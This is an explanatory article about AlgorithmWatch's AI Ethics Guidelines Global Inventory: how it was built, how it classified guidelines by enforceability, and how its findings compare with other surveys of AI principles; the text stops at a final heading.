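# AlgorithmWatch's AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory

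## What the inventory is, and how it was built and closed

The AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory is an online database of documents that set out ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, opened it in April 2019, rebuilt it in April 2020 and stopped accepting new entries in April 2024. It is still online as an archive of about 170 entries, most for documents from 2016 to 2020. Each entry lists who issued the document, where and when, and how far the issuer could enforce it.

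### AlgorithmWatch and its subject

Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig started AlgorithmWatch as an initiative. Since 2017 it has been a gGmbH, a German limited company with charitable status, and it is now based in Zurich as well as Berlin. In June 2026 it had 26 employees and interns, with Spielkamp as executive director, according to its *Transparency & Governance reporting*. Three foundations (Alfred Landecker, Mercator and Schöpflin) and a German federal ministry each supplied more than a tenth of its 2025 budget. The inventory never had its own funder, which contributed to its closure.

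AlgorithmWatch focuses on automated decision-making (ADM), its preferred term for systems that use algorithms to make or prepare decisions about people, whether or not they use AI. Its early *Mission Statement* covers processes that predict or prescribe human action as well as those that decide automatically, so it applies to a fixed formula for scoring loan applicants as much as to a neural network. Although the inventory has "AI" in its title, AlgorithmWatch described the contents as principles for ADM systems. This wider term probably explains why the inventory includes papers on big data as well as AI.

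An AI ethics guideline is a published document that states principles for how people should develop or use AI. Such documents are soft law, meaning norms that set expectations of conduct but that a state cannot directly enforce. Sebastian Gießler and Leonard Haas, who classified the documents, distinguish them from academic ethics in their background essay for AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020). They place the guidelines closer to business ethics, where writers weigh commercial interests against right action and the goal is a socially accepted use of AI. Most of the documents do not address whether a machine could itself be a moral agent, a question that occupies many philosophers of AI.

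Many of these documents appeared within a few years. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for them until 23 April 2019 and found 84, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. They interpret the increase as a response to the rapid growth of AI research and the AI market. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), who review 200 guidelines in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, give a similar account, in which worries about privacy breaches, discrimination and security spread along with the use of AI.

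Guidelines also multiplied because public bodies responded to the worries by appointing expert committees, which wrote guidelines. Jobin and colleagues list committees of the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Singapore and the British House of Lords. Companies published principles too, including Google and the German software firm SAP in 2018. Jobin and colleagues also see a strong interest among issuers in shaping AI ethics to suit their own priorities. That seems right, because when AlgorithmWatch opened the inventory, the regulation of ADM was still, in its words, "hotly disputed", and publishing principles was an easy way to take a position.

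### From a starting point to a database

Anyone surveying these documents in early 2019 had to search for them. Library catalogues of scholarly work do not cover them, and Jobin and colleagues noted that there was no unified database. They assembled their sample from four web pages of links, a series of Google searches and the reference lists of documents they had already found.

AlgorithmWatch's first version, in April 2019, was a modest attempt to fill that gap. *Launch of our ‘AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory’* describes the list as a work in progress and a "starting point". The organisation expected omissions because its staff lacked the language skills to find everything and some issuers had not announced their guidelines widely. It asked readers to send in any it had missed through a form on the site.

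In the introduction to the first version of its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, AlgorithmWatch observed that the documents repeated much the same principles (transparency, non-discrimination, accountability, safety). It also noted that few companies had written their own guidelines. More often, a coalition or a university drafted a text and invited others to sign. AlgorithmWatch declined to attempt a full analysis and doubted that anyone ever would, since a single entry, *Ethically Aligned Design* by the engineers' association IEEE, ran to 290 pages.

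In the first version, all but about ten of the dated documents were from 2018 or 2019. The archive now has more than thirty entries dated 2017 or earlier, going back to the *Principles of Robotics* that a British research council issued in 2010. Some of the growth after April 2019 therefore came from finding old documents, so the rising totals are a poor measure of how fast organisations were writing new ones.

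By the middle of 2019 the list had 83 entries. AlgorithmWatch credited its readers' contributions for this in an interim review, but they had help. In May 2019 Veronika Thiel, who came to the project from health and social policy work in Britain, had begun a systematic search on AlgorithmWatch's behalf. Thiel, in *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("Much ado about little"), an article of early 2020 for the magazine of a German association of computing professionals, reports 109 entries from 95 issuers by October 2019. She counted the issuers by sector:

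| Sector | Issuers, October 2019 |
|---|---|
| Civil society | 25 |
| Private companies | 24 |
| Government | 18 |
| Universities | 9 |
| Industry associations | 7 |
| Professional associations | 5 |
| Other | 4 |
| International organisations | 3 |

The documents were hard to sort. Besides principles and guidelines, Thiel found recommendations, declarations, white papers, a directive, a "consideration" and three oaths. She mainly looked for texts that made clear how the issuer would ensure compliance, but she kept the others too.

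According to a note in Thiel's article, the public list stopped at June 2019 while the working database kept growing. AlgorithmWatch planned to publish the revised version in February 2020 and did so on 28 April. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, announced the relaunch with more than 160 entries, new categories, a search function and filters. They found that companies, governments and civil society were roughly equally represented, but that the great majority of the documents came from Europe and the United States, and they conceded that the inventory had few voices from the global South. This imbalance may partly reflect the gaps in language coverage that AlgorithmWatch had admitted at the start, and not only who writes guidelines.

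According to AlgorithmWatch's "About" page, Thiel, Haas and Gießler evaluated submissions before adding them to the database and maintained the collection, while Haas and Gießler revised and classified it. The page describes one clear exclusion, adopted legislation. They left it out because they considered it pointless to sort laws, which are binding by definition, by whether the issuer could secure compliance. They did include documents that had accompanied or influenced lawmaking.

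### What a record holds

Each record gives the issuer, the title with a link to the text, the country, the year, the issuer's sector and the category into which AlgorithmWatch put the document. The three categories are binding agreement, voluntary commitment and recommendation. The record for the charter of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, looks like this:

- **Issuer:** Open AI
- **Title:** Open AI Charter
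- **Country:** United States
- **Year:** 2018
- **Sector:** civil society
- **Category:** voluntary commitment

Entries do not include a summary of the document, a list of its principles or a note on who submitted it. A user can learn from the inventory that a text exists and what sort of body issued it, but must read the text to find out what it says.

The entries vary widely. They include the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in 2019, and the principles of large companies such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and Sony. They also include papers from the German trade union ver.di and the union federation DGB, a "Hippocratic oath" for data scientists from the French group DataforGood, the *Rome Call* of the Pontifical Academy for Life, and a set of principles from Užupis, a district of Vilnius whose residents declared it a republic. The inventory lists the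 *New York Times* as the issuer of its 2019 piece "Seeking Ground Rules for A.I." Some entries are hardly guidelines. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, is a research report about how people might misuse the technology.

The filters depend on each entry's labels, which are uneven in quality. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has three entries, each under a different sector: "civil society", "international organisation" and "intergovernmental organisation". Filtering by sector therefore finds only one of them at a time. The inventory dates UNESCO's report on the ethics of robotics to 2010, but Jobin and colleagues cite it as a 2017 publication. DeepMind appears under the United States, while Jobin and colleagues list it under the United Kingdom. Many records have no year. The entry for a Finnish government report on work and AI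 has the title and the issuing ministry's name swapped.

Some documents are in the database twice. The Internet Society's 2017 policy paper on machine learning is listed under both "Internet Society" and "The Internet Society". Mathematician and politician Cédric Villani's report on AI strategy for the French government is under both "French Strategy for Artifical Intelligence" (the inventory's spelling) and "Mission Villani". A paper on gender inclusion is listed under each of its publishers, the W20 (a women's group attached to the G20) and the Web Foundation, with a different country each time. These duplicates are easy to miss because the list is alphabetical by issuer.

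On the front page, AlgorithmWatch gives the inventory's total as 167 and the date of the last update as April 2020. On the "About" page, also dated April 2020, it writes that it has compiled 173. The site doesn't explain the difference. Somebody may have removed six entries and updated only one of the two pages, or one figure may include something that the other leaves out. Any clean-up missed the three duplicate pairs just described, so the 167 entries stand for at most 164 different documents. For most purposes, "more than 160", the figure that Haas and Gießler used, is the safest of the three.

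### The end of submissions, and the word "crowdsourced"

AlgorithmWatch kept the submission form open for four years after the last update. It then wrote in a notice on the site that it had built the inventory from its own resources, without dedicated funding, that it could no longer maintain it, and that "efforts to crowdsource it have failed". It stopped accepting submissions as of April 2024 and promised to keep the repository online. AlgorithmWatch does not report on the site how many submissions readers had sent since 2020 or what the crowdsourcing efforts involved.

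The admission seems at odds with the database's reputation. Hagendorff (2020), who used the inventory to check his own selection of guidelines for gaps in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, called it "a crowdsourced, comprehensive list". On the "About" page, AlgorithmWatch thanks 28 contributors by name "and many more". One of them, Katharina Zweig, co-founded AlgorithmWatch, so not all were outsiders. Still, 28 named contributors is a respectable number for a small project, and it is hard to call the crowdsourcing a failure.

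The two can be reconciled by separating finding documents from maintaining them. Outsiders helped find documents, as AlgorithmWatch acknowledged in its 2019 interim review and at the relaunch. It is impossible to tell how much they contributed, because the records do not distinguish readers' tips from documents Thiel found herself. But three named people at AlgorithmWatch did the checking, classifying and upkeep, and there is no sign that volunteers ever took over any of it. The notice mentions the failed efforts directly after the sentence about maintenance, which suggests that maintenance was the part AlgorithmWatch had hoped to hand over. So "crowdsourced" is accurate for some of the entries but misleading for the database as a whole. AlgorithmWatch itself had rejected the description "comprehensive" on the first day.

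Upkeep was also harder to delegate to readers than finding missing guidelines. Reporting a missing guideline takes a reader a few minutes, but keeping 167 records correct means following up dead links, new editions and changed policies for as long as the site exists, and without a budget nobody had that job.

As of December 2026, AlgorithmWatch appears to have made no later statement about the archive. The front page still has an invitation to submit a guideline, but it links to a form marked as closed. AlgorithmWatch gives an e-mail address on the form page for corrections to existing entries.

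## How guidelines were classified, and why so few counted as enforceable

Choosing the category took more judgement than any other part of an entry. For the relaunch in April 2020, Haas and Gießler sorted the documents by whether the issuer had the means and procedures to secure compliance. AlgorithmWatch warns on the "About" page that the categories are unsuitable for judging the quality or accuracy of a document's ethical positions. The scheme can class a carefully argued university report as a recommendation and a single page of company principles as a binding agreement.

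### The three categories

AlgorithmWatch defines them as follows:

- A *binding agreement* is a policy whose issuer "has the means [or processes] to sanction non-compliance". AlgorithmWatch includes here, in particular, guidelines from government institutions and professional associations, certificates that the issuer can revoke, and companies with structures for enforcing their own guidelines. An ethics board or ombudsperson is such a structure if people can contact it about a violation and it then has "at least powers to question the company's decision".
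- A *voluntary commitment* is a set of clear guidelines that an organisation or individual agrees to comply with, but that do not specify the consequences of non-compliance. Codes of conduct, voluntary agreements and oaths are the examples given.
- A *recommendation* is a set of guidelines that the issuer addresses to other actors, or that demand measures the issuer cannot implement itself. Examples are an NGO's catalogue of demands and the results of an expert panel.

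An ethics board is enough to make a guideline count as a binding agreement if people can complain to the board and it can then query the decision. The board doesn't need the power to stop a product or discipline anyone.

The other two categories, recommendations and voluntary commitments, differ in whom the issuer is addressing. Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022), in *Politics by Automatic Means?*, a critique of AI ethics from the standpoint of workers, note that the G20 drew on the OECD's principles when it adopted its own. The inventory classes the OECD's text as a recommendation and the G20's as a voluntary commitment. The labels make sense if the OECD was advising governments and the G20 leaders were committing themselves, but a reader who filters by category will find closely related principles in two places.

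Thiel uses Apple as an example of what can happen when a commitment has no stated consequences. Apple belongs to the Partnership on AI, a coalition whose members promise to work towards protecting people's privacy and security. The inventory lists the coalition's tenets as a voluntary commitment. For quality control, Apple staff nevertheless listened to users' requests to the voice assistant Siri without their explicit consent. According to Thiel, Apple stopped only when threatened with a class action.

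AlgorithmWatch's inventory excludes laws that parliaments have adopted, so its design keeps the number of enforceable entries low.

### Three counts in twelve months

AlgorithmWatch and its researchers counted the enforceable documents three times between April 2019 and April 2020. In the first version of the inventory, AlgorithmWatch found "only three or four examples" with any sign of oversight or enforcement. Almost all the documents were voluntary commitments, and most only made statements such as "we will ensure our data sets are not biased". Few explained how to put the principles into practice. AlgorithmWatch gave no total alongside this count, so it can't be converted to a percentage.

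Thiel's evaluation of October 2019 was more systematic. She started with the issuers and judged that 54 of the 95 might be able to impose binding rules. Companies can bind themselves, associations can bind their members, and governments can refuse to buy software from firms that break the rules. The international conference of data protection commissioners can make demands of companies but cannot enforce them. The figure of 54 equals the sum of the companies (24), government bodies (18), industry associations (7) and professional associations (5) in her table of issuers, so she seems to have counted issuers by type rather than checked each one's powers.

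When Thiel then examined the documents, she assumed that pledges and oaths were meant to be binding, whereas "principles" and "guidelines" were closer to statements of intent. This was partly in fairness to companies, since some publications clearly only stated views. Google's research division, for instance, had described ethical principles for software developers without requiring anyone to follow them. That left 32 entries, from 30 issuers, that should have had some way to enforce them. She could not establish whether 12 entries, mostly from companies and industry associations, were binding.

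Among the 32, she found the following:

| Monitoring or certification evident? | Entries | Share of the 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 9% |
| Partly | 4 | 13% |
| No | 25 | 78% |

The four partial cases mentioned an oversight body but left its authority unclear. Counting them generously as mechanisms, 7 of the 32 entries had one, which is 22 per cent of that group and 6 per cent of all 109 entries in the database. The 22 per cent figure is more informative, because the other 77 entries include many documents in which nobody would expect a mechanism. The remaining 25 of the 32 texts looked like promises but gave outsiders no visible way to check whether the issuer had kept them. Thiel could count only what issuers had made public, so she would have missed any internal procedure a company had not disclosed.

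In April 2020 Haas and Gießler reported that only ten of more than 160 documents had practical enforcement mechanisms. Companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, while states mainly made recommendations for administrative bodies. For example, the inventory lists voluntary commitments from Deutsche Telekom, SAP, Sony and Vodafone, and nearly all its documents from ministries and parliaments are recommendations. Many issuers also played down their own documents by calling them proposals or aids to orientation. The inventory was skewed towards Europe and the United States, and more broadly towards the wealthy countries of the OECD.

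Haas and Gießler single out the guidelines of IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers. They write that Facebook, Google and Twitter do not implement these guidelines, although many of those companies' engineers are IEEE members. They offer no evidence for this, and the argument is a little unfair to IEEE, since an employee's membership does not commit the employer. The argument does identify a real limit on professional associations, which can discipline an engineer even though the employer usually decides what to build.

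### Ten or eight

The figures in the database differ slightly from those in the article. Cole and colleagues report that it contains 8 binding agreements, 44 voluntary commitments and 115 recommendations. They give the total as 173, as on the "About" page, but their three numbers add up to 167, the total on the front page.

AlgorithmWatch has not explained why the article lists ten enforceable documents and the database eight. Somebody may have removed six entries after the relaunch, including two binding ones, or Haas and Gießler may have reclassified two documents. The difference hardly affects the overall finding, since the enforceable share is 5.8 per cent in the article (ten of 173) and 4.8 per cent in the database (eight of 167).

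### Why the share is so small

Few guidelines counted as enforceable largely because of the kinds of documents AlgorithmWatch collected. Recommendations make up 69 per cent of the 167 entries, and an issuer by definition cannot enforce a recommendation on the people it addresses. Amnesty International, for example, cannot compel a software company to respect the *Toronto Declaration*. Without the recommendations, 8 of the remaining 52 documents are binding, or 15 per cent, which is still low but about three times the share for the whole inventory.

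The state documents mostly give advice because many were written by expert commissions, data protection authorities and parliamentary committees, whose job is to advise.

Thiel is blunter about companies, which she says still rank profit far above ethics. She does not think all technology firms are bad, and she mentions some that are trying to build algorithms to reduce discrimination. But many rush to secure money from investors, and as long as investors want quick returns, ethical principles are likely to come second. Publishing principles, meanwhile, costs a company almost nothing, since it can write down or copy a few catchwords and put them on its website without legal consequences.

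Thiel also rejects the excuse that the software industry needs time to catch up. Companies have discussed corporate social responsibility for decades, and the United Nations has had its Global Compact, a set of principles for business, since 1999. Her remedies include a seal for ethically designed software and regulation modelled on the rules for medical devices. Her account of why companies avoid enforcement is plausible, but her figures cannot test it. They show only that enforcement mechanisms were missing, and don't distinguish a young company that had not yet set one up from one that never intended to.

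### The eight binding agreements

AlgorithmWatch lists these documents as binding:

| Issuer | Document | Year | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEL (France) | *ADEL* | 2018 | Private sector |
| Association for Computing Machinery (US) | *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* | 2017 | Industry association |
| Google (US) | *Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* | 2019 | Private sector |
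| Government of Canada | *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* | 2019 | Government |
| National Research Council Canada | Advisory statement on ethics in AI and big-data research | 2019 | Government |
| reputable AI (international) | *The Principles* | No date | Private sector |
| Telefónica (Spain) | *Principles* | 2018 | Private sector |
| The White House (US) | *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* | 2020 | Government |

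The records do not give reasons for the labels, so users have to work out where the sanction is supposed to come from. Some of the titles make a sanction seem unlikely. The National Research Council's document is titled an "advisory statement", and the White House text is guidance on how to regulate AI.

Only the White House guidance is dated after Thiel's count. The increase from her three clear cases to eight or ten must therefore come mainly from older documents that AlgorithmWatch found later or judged more leniently.

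**Google's advisory council.** This entry is for a committee rather than a guideline. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker presented it as a complement to the company's internal procedures for applying the AI principles it had published the previous June. According to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, Google asked eight people to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias. Within a week, one had declined and Google staff had started a petition against another.

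On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council before it had met, adding a note to Walker's post that it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Bryson (2019), a council member, recalls in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the first meeting was still a few weeks away. The members were going to spend a whole day of it testing a proposed policy on face recognition.

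The council had been gone for more than a year when AlgorithmWatch relaunched the inventory with the council listed under "binding agreement". The label would have been doubtful even if the council had survived. Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) describes the council's purpose as providing recommendations to Google, other companies and researchers. Its members could presumably have questioned a draft policy, which comes close to AlgorithmWatch's minimum. But the definition also requires hearing complaints about violations, which is a different job from making recommendations. The principles the council was meant to support have their own entry, as a voluntary commitment.

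In October 2019, Thiel placed the 2017 statement from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a membership body for computing, among the 12 unclear cases. She saw hints in the text that the association was setting a standard for its members, but she found no public evidence of a mechanism to enforce it. She could not tell whether the statement had the same standing inside ACM as its industry standards.

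Six months later the statement was listed as a binding agreement. The AlgorithmWatch record has two additional links, and one of them may contain what Thiel was missing. Or Haas and Gießler may have applied their definition literally, since it names professional associations as typical issuers of binding policies. ACM would then qualify because it could sanction its members, whether or not it would ever do so over this statement.

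The strongest of the eight is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a set of rules for federal departments that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit or admit someone to the country. In October 2019, Thiel named a Canadian self-commitment, apparently this one, as the only government entry that was more than a suggestion. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and compliance was required a year later (Government of Canada, 2021).

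Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that currently has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The result places the system at one of four impact levels, from little or none to very high, and the obligations increase with the level. Under the April 2023 version of the rules, a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels, and a system at the highest level needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of government administration. At every level, departments must test for unintended bias and tell people how to challenge a decision.

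The same version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's text says that non-compliance can lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. For details, it refers to a general compliance framework with separate appendices for institutions and individuals. No other document on the list has a sanction of this kind that is as easy to find. However, the sanction is discretionary, and the government would be punishing its own departments.

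The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official in each department approve a summary of how a system met the requirements and submit it before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly overview. The review called this a new reporting requirement, which suggests that for five years the Secretariat had no routine way of knowing whether departments complied. It also proposed changing the section on consequences, because that section duplicated a broader policy.

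The directive is still in force. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, says it applies to about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems, and departments can apply to a review board for exceptions. Systems from before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the current version, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide by the vendor Button. The government's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive before they adopt AI.

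### What the label measures

Canada's directive is also the entry closest to being a law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes Treasury Board directives as setting mandatory requirements for federal organisations, and this one rests on a statute. It is in the inventory only because no parliament passed it. The clearest case of enforcement therefore barely qualified for the inventory, which is roughly what one would expect of a collection of soft law.

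The definition of "binding" refers to the issuer's powers, but the classifiers must have looked at the documents too, because the three Government of Canada entries on the AlgorithmWatch list have different labels. The directive is binding, a web page on responsible use is a voluntary commitment and a white paper is a recommendation. Sorting them this way is sensible, but it makes the ACM's label hard to defend, since Thiel found nothing in or around the ACM statement to back it up.

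The inventory classified associations' guidelines inconsistently. Professional associations are among the typical issuers of binding policies under its definition, and Thiel had expected IEEE's principles to oblige its members. Yet all three IEEE entries are classified as recommendations, and the German Informatics Society's ethical guidelines as a voluntary commitment. A quality seal from the German AI association is also classified as a voluntary commitment, although AlgorithmWatch gives revocable certificates as an example of a binding agreement.

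The label also doesn't indicate date or scale. A user who filters for binding agreements gets Canada's rules for dozens of institutions alongside a Google committee that never met, with nothing to tell them apart. Researchers studying enforcement can use the filter to find candidates, but they then need to check each one.

The overall count is more reliable than the individual labels. Removing Google's council and the ACM statement leaves six binding documents out of 167, or 3.6 per cent. Keeping both and reclassifying the three IEEE texts, the Informatics Society's guidelines and the German seal as binding gives thirteen, or 7.8 per cent. In both cases, AlgorithmWatch's researchers could identify no means of enforcement for more than nine in ten of the documents they collected.

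## How the inventory compares with other surveys of AI principles

AlgorithmWatch's inventory is a directory that sorts documents by issuer and enforceability, which helps people find guidelines and compare the organisations behind them. Most other surveys of AI principles are content analyses. Researchers read each document, label passages with codes such as "privacy" or "explainability", and count how many documents contain each code. This can show which principles the organisations share and which they leave out.

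A larger collection of AI principles doesn't necessarily reflect a more thorough search, because each team had its own rule for what to collect. Writers sometimes compare the collections by size. For example, *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article in an IEEE magazine, lists the inventory's "over 150" frameworks alongside surveys of 80, 36 and 634 documents or programmes.

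### Three content analyses

Jobin and colleagues wanted to know whether a global agreement on AI ethics was emerging, so they searched widely. They accepted documents from any public or private institution, in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, that referred to AI in the title or description and took a moral position on what people should do. They found 27 of their 84 documents through the four pages of links, 28 through Google searches, 17 through reference lists and 12 by watching for new releases.

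The four pages they used were a list of resources by Paula Boddington, a blog post by Alan Winfield and two pages from the Future of Life Institute. AlgorithmWatch's list was not among their sources, and their June 2019 preprint does not refer to AlgorithmWatch, probably because the inventory opened in the month their search ended.

One researcher attached 3,457 codes to the texts, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these into thirteen categories and merged them into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, in 73 of the 84 documents, and solidarity the least common, in six. Issuers often used the same word but wanted different things. To make AI more transparent, for example, data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

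Hagendorff chose a much smaller sample of 22 guidelines to see what the major ones had in common and what they omitted. He left out documents more than five years old and those about a single country other than the United States or China. He also excluded most company policies but kept a few that media coverage had made well known, including Google's and Microsoft's. Only three of the 22 discussed protection for whistleblowers, and only two discussed the hidden work and resources that AI requires, such as data labelling and energy. He noticed that the most common topics were ones for which engineers already had technical fixes or could develop them.

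Hagendorff found three of the guidelines in his published paper, or 14 per cent of the sample, through the inventory. He does not mention the inventory in his 2019 preprint, which covers 21 guidelines. The published version adds only one guideline, a 2019 report from the AI Now Institute, so at least two of the three must already have been in the preprint. He probably used the inventory from early on and credited it later.

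*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared how 36 prominent documents interpreted similar principles. It sorted 47 individual principles into eight themes. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld's team excluded purely descriptive texts and those about a single application, such as facial recognition, and kept the sample small so that readers could compare the documents side by side.

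They found some sharp differences. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards mentions that AI can obtain more information from people than they have consented to give. An Indian discussion paper on AI strategy instead calls for teaching the public enough to give effective consent. A directory would list both as government documents without showing this difference.

The three teams found these shares of documents covering the most common themes:

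| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Hagendorff (22) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 73% | 94% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 77% | 97% |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 82% | 97% |

The same themes are the most common in all three surveys, but the percentages are hard to compare. Privacy appears in just over half of the documents in one survey and in nearly all of them in another. Some of this difference must come from the choice of documents, and some from how broad the categories are, since a theme that combines several principles is easier to find in a text than a single principle.

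The documents also vary widely in length and type. In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues describe a range from short position statements to verbatim records of democratic debates. In Hagendorff's sample, Microsoft's principles are 75 words long and the longer of two IEEE texts has more than 108,000 words, but each counts as one document.

### A study built on the inventory

Corrêa and colleagues made the fullest use of the inventory. They objected to choosing documents by popularity, because a description of the world's views should include as many views as possible. They also complained that none of the three earlier teams had released the data needed to replicate their findings. AlgorithmWatch's list was public, so they could start from its 167 documents.

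Corrêa and colleagues' second source was Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP), a repository of 90 documents that came out of a review by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu. LAIP is more useful for connecting the principles of different issuers than for judging their force. After removing duplicates, the team searched the web for more documents in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, and ended up with 200 from 37 countries. The two source lists add up to 257 entries, so they must have dropped at least 57, as duplicates or for other reasons. They don't say how many of the 200 came from each source.

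Team members each read a share of the documents and recorded details such as the country, type of institution and principles. One person then reviewed all the work. The study therefore did not have to rely on AlgorithmWatch's uneven labels, but rereading could not make up for documents missing from the list.

Western Europe produced 63 of the 200 documents, the United States 58 and Canada 11, together about two thirds of the total. East Asia produced 23, including 11 from China. Seven came from Latin America, but only one from Africa and one from India.

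The inventory had similar gaps. In a footnote to their preprint, Corrêa and colleagues counted only two entries from Southern Africa and Southern Asia and none from Latin America. They also wrote that it had nothing from before 2013, which is wrong, so the count may be slightly off. If they were right about Latin America, all seven Latin American documents in their sample came from LAIP or from their own searches, which covered Spanish and Portuguese. Those searches seem to have added almost nothing from Africa or India.

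A skewed source list can therefore affect a later study even when the researchers know about the skew and try to correct it, because they can fill only the gaps that their own languages and search terms can reach. A team based largely in Brazil was well placed to find Latin American documents but had no similar advantage with African ones.

Jobin and colleagues found a geographic imbalance without using the inventory, so the inventory is not its only cause. The United States and Britain accounted for 34 of their 84 documents, and Africa and South America appeared only through international organisations. This is better evidence of a real imbalance than the agreement between the inventory and a study that reused it, although Jobin and colleagues also searched only in European languages.

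Corrêa and colleagues blame language limits, a lack of representative databases and their own unfamiliarity with where to look. They add that searching for "guidelines" may be part of the problem. Seventeen of the African Union's 55 members had laws on data protection and privacy, and Mauritius had published an AI strategy, but little of this activity took the form they were searching for. The inventory has the same limitation because it excludes adopted legislation.

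The dates may be skewed too. Of the 200 documents, 129 were from 2017 to 2019, with a peak of 61 in 2018. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) write in *AI Ethics Guidelines* that the production of guidelines has recently slowed, citing Corrêa and colleagues, presumably for this review. The slowdown may be real, but the inventory was last updated in April 2020, so a sample built on it would include fewer documents from after 2019 even if organisations had kept publishing at the same rate. The team's own web searches could only partly correct for that.

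Corrêa and colleagues classed 56 per cent of their documents as recommendations, 24 per cent as self-regulation or voluntary commitments, and 20 per cent as government regulation. In the inventory, recommendations make up 69 per cent and voluntary commitments 26 per cent. The shares of voluntary commitments are similar, but the other categories don't match because Corrêa and colleagues' "government regulation" includes non-binding guidance from public bodies, much of which AlgorithmWatch would have called recommendations.

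They found that 98 per cent of the documents offered non-binding guidelines and 4.5 per cent proposed legally binding rules. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because a document could do both. The nine documents that proposed binding rules apparently all came from governments, since 18.7 per cent of the 48 or so government documents, which is also nine, proposed such rules. Canada, Germany and Britain produced six of them.

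That 4.5 per cent is only coincidentally close to the 4.8 per cent of inventory entries that AlgorithmWatch labels as binding agreements. AlgorithmWatch's label can cover a company's internal rules, whereas Corrêa and colleagues asked whether a document proposed binding law. They could therefore include a parliamentary report calling for a ban in their 4.5 per cent, while AlgorithmWatch could label the same report a recommendation.

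### Enforcement in 634 programmes

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University surveyed 634 soft-law programmes for AI and summarised the results in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation, roughly six times the inventory's rate.

To be included, a programme had to be soft law, address the governance of AI, and date from no later than the end of 2019. This covers more kinds of document than the inventory was designed for. *Soft law 2.0*, another summary of the project, breaks the programmes down by type:

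| Type of programme | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54% |
| Principles | 158 | 25% |
| Standards | 60 | 9% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 4% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3% |
| Certification or voluntary programme | 16 | 3% |
| Voluntary moratorium or ban | 12 | 2% |

Standards and certification schemes may well include some form of checking, which could raise the rate, but they can't explain the whole gap. Even if every programme outside the first two rows had a mechanism, which is surely too generous, those programmes would account for only 132 of the roughly 190 that have one. The other 58 would still make up 12 per cent of the recommendations, strategies and principles, more than double the inventory's share.

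Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how each survey defined a mechanism. Gutierrez and Marchant counted "levers", meaning actions an organisation can take, and "roles", the people or groups who carry them out. Levers include staff training, internal procedures, indicators, a budget and verification by a third party. Roles include committees, dedicated units, commitment from senior management and "champions" who promote the programme inside the organisation. A company that trained its engineers in its principles could therefore count as having a mechanism. AlgorithmWatch would look for consequences for engineers who ignored the training, or at least a way for outsiders to complain.

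The two definitions reflect different ideas of how soft law works. Gutierrez (2021) explains in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* that soft law depends on aligning incentives, and that an organisation creates mechanisms once it believes enforcement is in its interest. According to *Soft law 2.0*, a company might comply to protect its reputation, to obtain insurance, or to avoid stricter legislation, as video game publishers did when they created their own age ratings. On this view, training and budgets matter because they show that an organisation is acting on its principles. AlgorithmWatch was more interested in what happens when an organisation has incentives to ignore its principles.

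Both approaches are reasonable, but their results are not interchangeable. The 30 per cent is a fair estimate of how often issuers mention some way of putting a programme into practice. It is weak evidence about sanctions, and a public mention does not prove that the mechanism operates. AlgorithmWatch's figure of about 5 per cent is a better estimate of how often anyone can hold an issuer to its commitments, despite the problems with individual labels.

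The broader survey also supports AlgorithmWatch's point that most guidelines address other people. Gutierrez and Marchant judged that 82 per cent of the programmes were meant to influence outsiders as well as the organisation that adopted them. They gave Google's AI principles and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines as examples of purely internal programmes.

### Newer collections

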